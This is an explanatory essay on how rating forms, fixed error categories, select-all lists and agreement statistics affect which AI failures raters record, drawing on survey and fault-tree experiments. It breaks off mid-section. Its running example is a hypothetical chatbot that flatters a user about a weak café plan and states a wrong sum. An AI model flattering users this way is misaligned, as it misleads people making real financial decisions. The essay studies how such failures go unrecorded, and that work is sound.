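# How Annotation Interfaces and Fixed Error Categories Affect Which AI Failures Raters Report

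## How a rating form turns model failures into recorded errors

Developers of chatbots, translation systems and other text-generating AI learn much of what they know about their models' mistakes from ratings. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, reads an output and fills in a rating form. The form consists of the instructions, questions, labels, screen layout and any answers already filled in. Many forms contain an error taxonomy, a fixed list of named failure types such as "incorrect information" or "repetition", and the rater sorts whatever is wrong into those types. The answers are then combined into a result such as "the model makes factual errors in 8% of its replies".

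That percentage depends on both the model and the form. When a reply goes wrong in a way that fits none of the labels (an off-list failure), the rater may see the problem but have no label to record it under, or may miss it because they read the reply with the listed types in mind. Lists can also help, since a label may remind a tired rater to check for that type of error.

### Raters and the uses of their ratings

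Researchers have traditionally asked people, often crowd workers hired online, to rate generated text on a numbered scale. In *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of evaluating generated text, Reiter (2026) finds that scales work less well now that models write fluently and the remaining faults are inaccuracies, omissions and poor fit to context. Some crowd workers also hand the task to a language model. More researchers therefore ask knowledgeable people to mark specific problems in a text, which makes the choice of problems on the form matter more than it did when raters only picked a number.

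Language models are now more common raters than people, at least in research. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation. Language-model judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, compared with 43% for human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. In the papers that did check, judges tracked human opinion of overall quality moderately well, but for fluency and coherence the typical correlation was around 0.4 or lower. These results are for quality scores rather than error labels, so they apply only loosely here, but they give little reason to assume that a judge that agrees with people on overall quality also fills in a detailed form well.

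*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, for which more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of chatbot replies. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience in software. Developers use such data to build reward models, which score a chatbot's replies while it trains. If raters consistently pass over some kind of failure, the data won't train the reward model to penalise it.

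People also use ratings to rank models on benchmarks and to help decide whether a new version is ready for release. After release, people sort reports of harm into categories in much the same way. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such reports, hosts several taxonomies, some for causes and some for harms.

### One flawed answer on four forms

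Suppose a user tells a chatbot they plan to put their savings into a café. Rent will be £2,000 a month, and they expect 400 customers a month to spend £6 each. The chatbot replies that this is a wonderful, carefully thought-out plan that will bring in £2,800 a month and leave £800 after rent. The reply has two faults. The sum is wrong, because 400 times £6 is £2,400. It also flatters the user about a plan that leaves £400 a month for wages, ingredients and everything else.

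| Form | Record of the wrong sum | Record of the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, 0 to 4 | A lower score, with no reason attached | Perhaps a lower score, with no reason attached |
| Select-all list of error types | A tick at "contains incorrect information" | None, unless the rater stretches another label |
| Marked error spans with severity | "£2,800" highlighted as a major error | The praise highlighted, if some error type covers it |
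| Free-text box | A remark, if the rater thinks to make one | A remark, if the rater thinks to make one |

The first two rows follow a real form. Raters for *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, scored each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and on several other scales, and ticked boxes for faults such as incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information, repetitions and contradictions. There was no box for flattery. A conscientious rater might record flattery by ticking the box about false premises, but the guidelines describe that box in two ways. In one place it means that the reply fails to address a false premise, and in another that the instruction rests on one. A tick therefore doesn't show whether the rater found a fault in the reply or was describing the question.

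A select-all list also hides repeated faults, because three wrong sums in a reply produce the same tick as one. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about a form on which raters ticked every error type that applied to each sentence. (NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by computer.) Errors can be counted properly if raters mark error spans, the stretches of text they think are wrong, and machine translation researchers often use this method. It works badly for omissions, though. The café reply doesn't mention wages, so there is no text to highlight where the warning should have been.

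Raters can report any kind of failure in a free-text box, but the length of their answer may be limited. In Wang and colleagues' project, raters explained each preference in one or two sentences of 10 to 50 words, which is enough to describe the wrong sum but possibly not both faults.

A rating form includes its layout and default answers as well as its labels. Calò, Penkert and Mahamood (2025), in *Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces*, asked three usability experts to assess four rating screens from published studies against seven standard design principles, scoring each principle from 0 (not met) to 2 (met). The best screen averaged 1.19 and the worst 0.29. The experts objected to long technical instructions, misplaced free-text fields and questionable default answers, such as a slider preset to some value. If a rater leaves that slider alone, the default is recorded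 as a rating. The experts agreed only weakly with one another, and the study did not measure whether better screens would have changed any ratings.

### The steps from failure to statistic

Before a failure appears in a statistic, the rater has to notice it, judge that it is a failure, find a label for it and record it, and then someone has to count the records. A failure can be lost at any of these steps. The rater of the café reply may not check the multiplication. The rater may notice the praise but take it for ordinary politeness, or disapprove of it but find no suitable box. Even a rater who finds the right box may skip it to save effort, a habit that survey researchers call satisficing.

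For *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026), nine raters checked the same 50 queries from tests of image search. They agreed moderately well on whether a query was valid but less well on exactly what was wrong with it. Some of these disagreements have no right answer. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give the example of a match report that credits player A with 2 points when A scored 1 and player B scored 2. Either the number or the name could be wrong. One research team settled such cases by giving raters a fixed order of preference among labels, which makes the records consistent but does not establish which mistake the system made.

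For a given type of failure, the expected number of records is the true number multiplied by the chance of surviving each step, with label-finding and recording taken together:

expected records = N × P(noticed) × P(judged a failure, if noticed) × P(labelled and recorded, if judged a failure)

Epidemiologists have long reasoned this way about disease statistics. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) work through a case in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and doctors or laboratories report 55% of those cases. Health agencies therefore learn of about 30% of infections (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.55) and must multiply the reported figure by roughly 3.4 to get the true one.

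In a hypothetical example, two types of model failure each occur 100 times, but only one type is on the form's list.

| | True number | Noticed | Judged a failure | Labelled and recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed type | 100 | 80 (× 0.8) | 72 (× 0.9) | 68 (× 0.95) |
| Off-list type | 100 | 50 (× 0.5) | 40 (× 0.8) | 12 (× 0.3) |

The two types of failure occur equally often, but raters record almost six of the listed type for every one of the off-list type. Most of this gap arises at the last step, where a failure of the listed type is about three times as likely to be recorded. Adding a label that raised the off-list type's chance at this step from 0.3 to 0.95 would bring it up to 38 records. That would still be fewer than the listed type has, because raters notice the off-list type less often, and a label wouldn't change that unless seeing it on the form also made them look for that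 type of failure.

Readers cannot tell from the final count alone where the losses happened. Raters who notice only 15% of a failure type, but judge and label nearly all of what they notice, also produce about 12 records. Better training or more reading time would address failures that raters miss, while a better list of categories would address those they notice but don't label.

The distortion can reverse a trend. Suppose a new version of the model halves failures of the listed type to 50 and doubles failures of the off-list type to 200. True failures rise from 200 to 250, but recorded failures fall from about 80 to about 58, so anyone using the records to decide on a release would see an improvement.

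The formula leaves out false alarms. It also leaves out misfiling, where a rater records a failure that isn't on the list under the closest label, which inflates that label's count.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues mention two ways to combine marks from raters who disagree on whether something is an error: take a majority vote, or keep everything that anyone marked. With three raters working independently at the rates in the table, keeping everything would yield about 97 records of the listed type and 32 of the off-list type, a ratio of three to one. Majority voting would yield about 76 and 4, a ratio of nineteen to one. Voting filters out careless marks, but it also removes failures that only one rater records.

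The number of recorded failures also depends on the unit counted. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, had a language model search the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. It found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries represented somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a single entry can cover many users. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw incident counts also combine how often harm occurs with how much people use the systems and how willing they are to report it.

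*Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) argues that poor task design often causes the thin or erratic records that project leaders tend to blame on raters, and that poor design and poor rating look alike from the outside. In its example, a team asks for "a good output from a chatbot" with no further instruction and gets inconsistent data. Recruiting better raters would not help, because they still would not know what the team wants. The 0.3 in the table reflects the same sort of problem.

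### Why designers use fixed lists

Designers mostly have good reasons to use fixed categories instead of free-text boxes. The strongest is that two teams using the same ten labels can compare their counts, and one team can compare this year's model with last year's. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) shows that without standard definitions and categories, analysts struggle to compare AI incidents across sectors and countries, or even to decide which events qualify as incidents.

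Fixed lists also save time. A rater can tick a box in a second and a computer can count the ticks, whereas someone has to read and sort every written comment. That person uses a taxonomy too, but applies it later and perhaps less carefully. Fixed lists also make it possible to train raters. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend written definitions, examples of each error type, and practice texts with known errors that a rater must pass before starting. Scoring those practice texts requires agreed categories.

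Designers can mix the approaches. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a form for reporting flaws in AI systems that accepts any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident, so that fewer reports are lost at intake. The designers found that accepting such a wide range requires more structured questions afterwards to tell the kinds of report apart, and they borrowed existing taxonomies of harms and flaws to do so. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a language model first describes each failure in a sentence or two, then compares the description with a pool of error types and adds a new type if none fits. This gives off-list failures a label, provided the model noticed them. But two systems may end up with different pools, which again makes the counts hard to compare.

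### What agreement between raters measures

Fixed lists also let designers calculate agreement, which researchers commonly treat as proof of quality. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* gives the formula as

kappa = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

where p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree and p_c is the share expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two raters read 100 chatbot replies and mark whether each contains an error:

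| | B: error | B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: error | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| A: no error | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 replies, so p_o is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.51, so kappa is 0.80, which many projects would accept as excellent. Suppose 20 of the 50 replies that both raters passed contain flattery and no other fault. Kappa is still 0.80, since it depends only on whether the raters match. If rater A starts marking the flattery and rater B does not, they agree on only 70 replies and kappa drops to about 0.42, even though rater A now reports more of the real faults.

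Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about classrooms in *Modernizing Ground Truth*. If researchers define student engagement as raising hands, raters will agree almost perfectly but miss the quiet student who is following closely. Thomas and colleagues would use low agreement as a clue to where a definition is unclear, and they object to treating a kappa of 0.8 as a pass mark.

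Projects can also produce agreement by filtering. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each pair of replies and kept the three that agreed most. They dropped pairs if even those three ratings differed widely, or if any rater had marked the pair as having no valid reply. The remaining ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they credit to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to the filtering. Much of what they removed was probably careless rating, but the same filtering would have removed the rating of someone who alone noticed a real problem.

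Rare failures cause the opposite problem, because kappa can be low for a rare finding even when raters agree on nearly every case. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) describes this as the "kappa paradox". In *BAIT* (2026), a study of wording in news articles that can bias readers, two raters agreed on whether a bandwagon appeal was present in 45 of 50 articles, yet kappa was 0.23. One rater had marked three articles and the other four, so only one article was marked by both. A designer who deleted every category with a low kappa would delete this one, leaving raters no category for bandwagon appeals.

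### How seldom papers report errors

Even when raters record every error, published papers may leave those records out. Van Miltenburg and colleagues tried to use papers from the field's conferences to build a general taxonomy of errors in generated text, but gave up because the papers described too few errors. They then found that 29 of 71 papers from 2010, 2015 and 2020 that presented a text-generating system mentioned any error in its output. Five included an error analysis, in which raters systematically identify and categorise errors: none of 16 papers in 2010, one of 20 in 2015 and four of 35 in 2020.

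These figures cover only what authors reported, and they may have noticed much more. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point to tight page limits and to reviewers who accept papers without an error analysis as reasons for underreporting. The sample also predates what Reiter describes as a recent move towards marking specific problems. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend that authors who carry out an error analysis include a table of how often each error type occurred and describe the examples in the "Other" category. That category holds whatever the list leaves out, and a count alone does not show which failures those were.

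## Questionnaire experiments: listed answers, answer format and order

Survey researchers studied how a question's form affects the answers long before people began rating chatbots. Their main tool is the split-form experiment, in which they randomly assign people to different forms of the same question and compare the answers. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the form of the question.

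### Open and closed questions

Just after the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked people which one issue had mattered most in deciding how they voted. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021) gives the results for two forms of the question. The open form let respondents answer in their own words. The closed form listed five issues, including the economy, in random order and let respondents name another. On the open form, 35% of respondents named the economy, compared with 58% on the closed form. Issues outside the five made up 43% of the open answers but only 8% of the closed ones.

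If the two groups were otherwise alike, listing five issues eliminated about four in five off-list answers, even though respondents were free to go beyond the list. Some respondents may have changed their minds because seeing "the economy" reminded them of something that had mattered more. Others may have taken the five issues as the range of acceptable answers and picked the nearest. The percentages are consistent with both explanations. A list on a rating form would make the record more accurate if it reminded raters of something they had overlooked, but less accurate if it led them to choose a category that didn't fit.

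The loss was even greater in an experiment on work. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews a study in which Schuman and Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. The closed form listed high income, job security, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Only 1% of closed answers fell outside this list, compared with nearly 60% of open answers. Many people given the open form wanted pleasant work, good conditions or simply a job they liked. Dewey's *Other Problems with Polls* describes another of Schuman and Presser's questions, which asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life.

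| Question | Answer | Open form | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue that decided the vote | The economy | 35% | 58% |
| | Anything off the list | 43% | 8% |
| Most preferred in a job | Accomplishment (open form: stimulating work) | 21.3% | 59.1% |
| | Advancement (open form: promotion) | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| | Anything off the list | nearly 60% | 1% |
| Most important for children | To think for themselves | 4.6% | 61.5% |

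Because the first job list may have been a poor one, Schuman and Presser rebuilt it from the answers people had given on the open form and ran the experiment twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of open answers. Designers of error taxonomies often work the same way, reading a sample of outputs and naming the failures they find. The job experiments suggest that such a list can leave out a good deal even when it is built from real answers.

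Schuman and Scott (1987) deliberately listed answers that people rarely volunteer, including for a question about the most important world events since 1930. Few people mention the invention of the computer when a pollster asks for important events of the century, but, as Dewey notes, many choose it if it is on the list. Schuman and Scott concluded that survey questions cannot measure preferences "in an absolute sense", or even rank them in an absolute order, according to a passage quoted in Moore's *What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)* (2012). For error reports, this would mean that "factual errors are our most common problem" may be true only for the particular list of categories raters were given.

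All these questions asked for a single answer, so respondents who chose the economy could not name anything else. Many error forms let raters tick several boxes, and a rater who ticks "incorrect information" can still report flattery in a comment. Listed answers probably displace other answers less on these forms, though none of these experiments measured that.

### When a list helps

Answers to open questions still depend on what the question asks and how it is worded. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) compared two open questions about national and global problems. The traditional one asks for the most important problem facing the country today, and few people answer with global warming or the environment. In 2010 the polling firm Gallup put the share at 1%. Another question that year asked which problem would be the most serious for the world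 in the future if nobody did anything to stop it. Global warming and the environment was the top answer, at 25%, according to Stanford University. The two questions ask for different things, but neither had a list, so the answers depended on the question even without one. Raters would probably also give different remarks if asked "Is anything wrong with this reply?" rather than "Could this reply mislead someone?"

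People also skip open questions more often than closed ones, and coders can make errors when sorting the answers, according to *Can we trust measures of trust?*, which compares the two formats in questions about trust in media and politics. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence from Schuman and Presser that a well-made closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. Silber, Züll and Kühnel (2020), in *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, judge that in the early experiments both formats gave informative, high-quality data despite their differences.

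Lists are particularly useful as memory aids. Media researchers show people the names of newspapers or the previous day's television programmes and ask which ones they read or watched. Kalton and Schuman find that this raises the amount people report, but part of the increase may be false, because people also recognise things they read or watched before the period in question. Dewey recounts that when a magazine publisher showed people a set of articles, about 20% claimed to have read at least one, although none had yet appeared. A list of error types might likewise prompt raters to report failures they would have forgotten, along with some that are not there.

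### Answers that people must volunteer

Designers who worry about off-list failures usually add a residual category, such as "other" or "none of these". Pew's closed form had a weak version, since respondents could name another issue but had to think of doing so. Experiments on "don't know" answers indicate how much it matters whether such an option is visible. Schuman and Presser asked for opinions on two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. Kalton and Schuman report that 30% of respondents gave an opinion anyway, but 10% or fewer did so when the question explicitly offered "no opinion". Across a range of topics, first asking whether people had an opinion raised "don't know" answers by about 20 to 25 percentage points.

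Schuman's 2012 *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"* makes the general point that the share of "don't know" answers depends on how far a question encourages or discourages them, so it isn't an absolute quantity. Choosing "other" means reporting a finding rather than admitting ignorance, but like "don't know", raters can choose it when the listed options don't fit. By the same reasoning, a low count under "other" is poor evidence that an error taxonomy is complete.

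In his comment, Schuman also softens the 1987 conclusion. He describes the article with Scott as a short piece for natural scientists and rejects the view that poll percentages are worthless, but insists that analysts use judgement in interpreting them. The 1987 article recommended comparing groups or dates instead of relying on single percentages, since a fixed question should distort both sides of the comparison equally. The survey researcher Eleanor Singer objected, in a reply that Moore quotes, that a change over time is still "anchored in a particular measurement procedure".

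The job experiment gives some support to Singer. On the closed form, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but Kalton and Schuman report no such difference on the open form. A developer's comparison of two chatbots could be biased in the same way, even if both are rated on the same closed form, when one makes mostly listed errors and the other mostly unlisted ones.

### Select-all and item-by-item questions

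Questionnaire designers can present a set of answers as a select-all list, where people tick every entry that applies, or as item-by-item questions, where people answer yes or no for each entry.

The largest comparison comes from Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only 'Select Some That Apply'*. In the summer of 2018, Pew asked 4,581 US adults about twelve unpleasant experiences, six that might have happened to them personally and six that might have happened to them or their family. Half the sample got select-all lists and half got a separate question for each experience. A larger share of the group asked item by item reported each of the twelve experiences, by 8 percentage points on average.

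| Experience | Select-all | Item by item |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman | 36% | 52% |
| Lost a job and struggled to find another (self or family) | 51% | 63% |
| Filed for bankruptcy (self or family) | 27% | 37% |
| Treated for drug or alcohol addiction (self or family) | 28% | 32% |
| Denied coverage by a health insurer | 13% | 19% |

The ranking of the experiences hardly changed between formats. The six personal ones kept the same order, and among the family ones only bankruptcy and addiction treatment swapped places. Pew's researchers conclude that either format works for someone who only wants to know which answers are most common. If the same holds for error annotation, teams could use error counts from either format to decide what to fix first.

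However, it would not let them correct the counts, because no single multiplier would convert the select-all figures into the item-by-item figures. The item-by-item figure is 1.37 times the select-all figure for bankruptcy, but only 1.14 times for addiction treatment.

Rankings are also less stable for vaguer questions. In a 2017 experiment with 4,867 adults, Pew asked which personal traits described them well. "Honor and duty are my core values" ranked second, with 78%, when each trait was asked about separately, but fourth, with 44%, on a select-all list. Pew cannot fully explain a gap that large, but it points to other research in which question format affected answers about vague attitudes more than answers about concrete behaviour.

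Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, found a similar pattern among students at Washington State University. Students ticked an average of 4.1 options per question on select-all lists and said yes to 5.0 when asked about each option separately. The difference went the same way in all 16 comparisons, which covered two web surveys and one paper survey, and was statistically significant in 15. From 12 possible descriptions of the campus, students chose an average of 4.4 on the select-all list and 6.6 item by item, a difference of 18 percentage points per option. For 13 possessions they might own, the averages were 6.4 and 6.7, or about 2 points per option. The gap may have been larger for the campus descriptions because whether a campus is "friendly" is more debatable than whether someone owns a bicycle. Whether a chatbot's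 praise amounts to flattery is similarly debatable.

Lewis and Sauro dispute how much the choice between select-all and yes-or-no questions matters. In their *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, they asked US adults which shopping websites they had used. With 201 people and all the yes-or-no items in one grid, the two formats gave almost identical results, 54.06% for select-all and 54.11% for yes-or-no. With 260 people and yes-or-no questions asked one at a time, the figures were 55.4% and 58.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Lewis and Sauro suggest that the larger effects in other studies may come from asking questions one after another instead of in a grid.

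Part of Lewis and Sauro's case rests on a miscalculation. They put the gap in Smyth and colleagues' data at 0.7 percentage points because they divided the average number of ticks per question by the 128 options in all ten questions. Each question had 12.8 options on average, so the difference of 0.9 ticks is about 7 points, close to Pew's result. The students in that study also answered all the items of a question on one page, which weakens the idea that only separate questions produce a gap. Lewis and Sauro's own lists had just four or six well-known websites, so a hurried reader had little to skip, and their second survey was compatible with a gap of up to 6.9 points. A form with five error types may therefore produce results like theirs, while one with fifteen may produce results more like those of the student surveys.

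In the first survey, 72% of participants preferred the select-all list and 13% preferred the yes-or-no grid. Raters who work through hundreds of outputs might prefer the list even more strongly.

### Satisficing or yes-saying

Either of two habits would produce the gap that Pew found, so the format that gets more answers is not necessarily more accurate. On a select-all list, people may satisfice by ticking the first few options that seem right and miss others that are true. On an item-by-item form, they may say yes too readily, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and so select options that are false.

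Yes-saying, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, does exist. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed or disagreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals. According to Kalton and Schuman, 59.6% of the first group agreed, but only 43.2% of the second group disagreed. Without yes-saying, the two figures would match.

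To reduce this problem, Pew Research Center asked about experiences such as bankruptcy and addiction treatment, which few people would falsely claim and many would rather not admit. The researchers also replaced a bare "yes" with "Yes, has happened to me", because specific wording reduces yes-saying. They therefore took the higher figures to be more accurate, and Pew now avoids select-all questions in its online surveys where possible. The inference is reasonable, but nobody checked the answers against records. Kalton and Schuman had warned decades earlier that this kind of argument is valid only if its assumption about which way people err is correct.

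Smyth and colleagues found that item-by-item questions took students two and a half times as long on average as select-all lists, probably not only because of the extra clicks. Students who spent longer than average on a select-all list ticked 5.6 options, while faster ones ticked 3.7. On item-by-item questions, the figures were 5.2 and 5.0. These results are consistent with the select-all list letting some students rush and the item-by-item format slowing everyone down, although students with more to report would also take longer. To check for yes-saying, the researchers added a "neutral" or "don't know" option to two item-by-item questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, some of them should have moved to the new option, but the number of yeses did not fall.

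On balance, satisficing explains these survey results better. Whether higher counts would be more accurate on a rating form is less clear, because reporting an error in a chatbot's reply is not embarrassing and raters may feel that finding errors is their job. For example, if 20 of 100 replies contain flattery, raters using a select-all list might tick "flattery" for 10 of the 20. Asked a separate question about flattery for each reply, they might say yes to 15 of the 20 and also to 5 of the 80 replies without any. The second form gives the correct total of 20, but a quarter of those reports are false. A developer who only wants to know the rate of flattery might accept that, but one who uses the individual labels to train a reward model might not.

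The select-all format has another drawback, whichever habit is stronger. Smyth and colleagues point out that a blank box can mean that the option does not apply, that the person was undecided, or that they overlooked it. An explicit "no" at least shows that someone answered the question, though a bored rater can still click "no" for every option.

### Order and visibility

People who read a list tend to favour options near the top, while those who hear one over the telephone more often favour the last. When Smyth and colleagues gave students select-all questions, the faster students significantly favoured the first three options over the last three on eight of ten questions, and the slower students did so on only one. Satisficing would produce this pattern, since someone who stops early never reaches the bottom of the list.

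The effect is not always large. Pew Research Center measured it as the share of people who chose whichever option came first minus the share who chose whichever came last, in percentage points:

| Questions | Select-all | Item by item |
|---|---|---|
| Personal traits, 2017 | 14.4 | −1.4 |
| Political traits, 2017 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Personal experiences, 2018 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Family experiences, 2018 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
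| 65 questions from 21 surveys, 2015–2018 | 3 | 0 |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others, because most of those questions appeared in only one format and the two sets covered different topics. Kalton and Schuman also describe order effects as mostly slight. Survey designers often randomise the order anyway, which spreads the effect evenly across the answers but does not remove it. On a rating form, randomising would stop raters from learning where each label is.

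*What They See Is What We Get* (Couper and colleagues, 2004) compared web questions that displayed every option with drop-down boxes that hid some options until the respondent scrolled. People chose options more often if they could see them from the start. Raters given a scrolling menu of thirty error types may therefore choose mostly from the few they see first.

*Presenting Survey Items One at a Time Compared to All at Once* tested with thousands of internet volunteers whether people are more likely to quit when each question has its own screen, which avoids scrolling but takes more clicks. When the study included a 30-item questionnaire, 68.3% of people finished with items shown one at a time and 67.8% with items shown all at once, a difference well within chance. People who saw one item at a time also had fewer missing answers.

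### The cost of saying yes

In some questionnaires, answering yes leads to more questions than answering no. An interviewer might ask whether someone bought a coat this year and, if so, what it cost, where they bought it and who it was for. *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed versus Grouped Format* (Kreuter and colleagues, 2011) compared two ways of arranging such questions. The interleafed format put the follow-up questions directly after each yes, so respondents soon learned that answering no would get them through faster. The grouped format asked all the yes-or-no questions before any follow-ups. Respondents said yes more often in the grouped format.

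Yes-saying could also explain this result, since people might agree more freely when nobody asks for details. *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* (Eckman et al., 2014) tested the two explanations by comparing telephone survey answers with administrative records. The grouped version gave more accurate answers, so most of the missing yeses would have been true, though the underreporting did not occur for every question. This is stronger evidence than Pew had for its select-all experiment, because answers can be checked against the records without guessing which way people err.

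Long follow-ups can also make people quit a survey. Lozar Manfreda, Vehovar and Hlebec studied web questionnaires that asked people to list their social contacts and then answer questions about each one. People who listed many contacts tended to quit before they reached the additional questions. In an experiment by Neuert and Lenzner, reported in *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing*, more people abandoned a web survey when it contained more open follow-up questions.

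Forms for marking errors in text often have the same structure. For every error, the rater highlights an error span, chooses a type and sets a severity, whereas a text with no errors takes one click. The survey results predict that raters on such a form will learn to report less, and that the loss will be greatest where there is most to report. Consider a rater who has a 0.9 chance of recording the first error in a text, with each later error 0.9 times as likely to enter the record as the one before. For a text with n errors, the expected number of records is

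0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ = 9 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

In an invented example, a text with 2 errors yields 1.7 records on average and a text with 10 errors yields 5.9. The second text has five times as many errors but only about three and a half times as many records, so a bad system looks closer to a good one than it is. The gap would shrink in this way whenever raters become more reluctant to report with each error.

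Raters might also save effort by highlighting a whole sentence once instead of marking three mistakes in it separately, or by skipping minor errors that hardly seem worth three entries. As in the grouped arrangement, the form could let raters highlight everything that looks wrong before it asks for any types or severities. This may help less after the first text, because raters would then know about the follow-ups, whereas survey respondents usually meet them only once. Raters who receive a fixed fee per text have another reason to keep reports short, though professionals who expect someone to check their work may not act on it.

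### Survey respondents and raters

Most of these experiments concern opinions and memories. A list that leads a voter to pick the economy changes what the voter reports, and perhaps what comes to mind while answering, but not whether the voter had noticed the war in Iraq. These results therefore apply mainly to the labelling and recording steps between failure and statistic, and to some extent to the judgement step.

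Raters can reread the text in front of them, so they have less need of a list to help them remember. But a list might direct their attention, for example toward repetition and away from flattery. This has no parallel in a question about last year's bankruptcy, and survey answers cannot show whether it happens. Studies in which people judge the completeness of a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a breakdown, come closer to showing it, as do comparisons of select-all and item-by-item forms for labelling hate speech.

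Questions on rating forms are also harder to classify than most survey questions. Kalton and Schuman separate factual questions, which have a true answer that someone could in principle check, from opinion questions, which do not. They place a third kind in between, such as "Do you have street noise in this neighbourhood?", where people combine a fact with an evaluation of it. Answers to such questions often correspond poorly to measurements. "Does this reply contain incorrect information?" is mostly factual, but "Is this reply too flattering?" resembles the question about street noise, because the reply contains praise and the rater must decide how much is too much. Researchers can check which form leads raters to report a wrong sum correctly more often. They can also compare how raters report flattery on different forms, but they must agree on what counts as flattery before they can say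 which form gives more accurate answers.

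## Inspection experiments with planted or known defects

Someone who plants a mistake in a computer program knows exactly where it is, whereas survey researchers can seldom check which of two answers is true. The experimenter can then count how many reviewers miss the mistake under different conditions, such as with and without a checklist or with the files in a different order. Software engineers and radiology researchers have run experiments of this kind, and psychologists have done something similar by removing parts from diagrams. In the code and radiology experiments, people also examine material in front of them, as raters do.

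### A fault tree with missing branches

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment, published in 1978, that tested whether people who see an incomplete fault tree realise how much is missing. They gave college students a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The complete tree had six named branches and a residual category, "all other problems". For two other groups, the researchers deleted three of the named branches but kept the residual category. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures would fall into each category on their diagram.

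| Category | Complete tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | deleted |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | deleted |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | deleted |
| Starting system | 19.5% | deleted | 35.7% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | deleted | 34.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | deleted | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
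| Consistent figure for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The last row adds the percentages that students with the complete tree gave to the deleted branches and to "all other problems". Students who saw the first pruned tree should have moved 39 percentage points into "all other problems", but they moved about 6 and spread the rest over the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Students who saw the second pruned tree moved about 15 of the 53 points they should have moved.

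The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the complete tree and put 6.0% under "all other problems". Sixteen saw the first pruned tree and put 21.5% there, although 44.1% would have been consistent with the first group's answers. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the deleted branches' share to "all other problems", compared with about 16% for students who saw the same tree. With such small groups, some of that difference may be due to chance.

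Unlike the closed form in the election survey, the diagram had a line for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". People still underused that line. A visible "other" box on a rating form is therefore unlikely to make up for a poor list. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall than people who saw the complete tree did. A short list of error types might similarly make a chatbot's faults seem less common overall.

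The comparison is limited because the students estimated frequencies from general knowledge, whereas a rater has an actual reply to read and can notice flattery in it without a label. The students' task was more like that of a designer checking a draft error taxonomy for important omissions. The results show that people answered inconsistently when the list changed, but not which list produced better estimates, because no one established how often each cause actually stops cars from starting.

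### Why the residual category stays small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might not think of the unlisted causes, which psychologists call a problem of availability. The categories might be ambiguous, so that people think of a loose ignition wire but file it under "battery". Or people might trust that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes.

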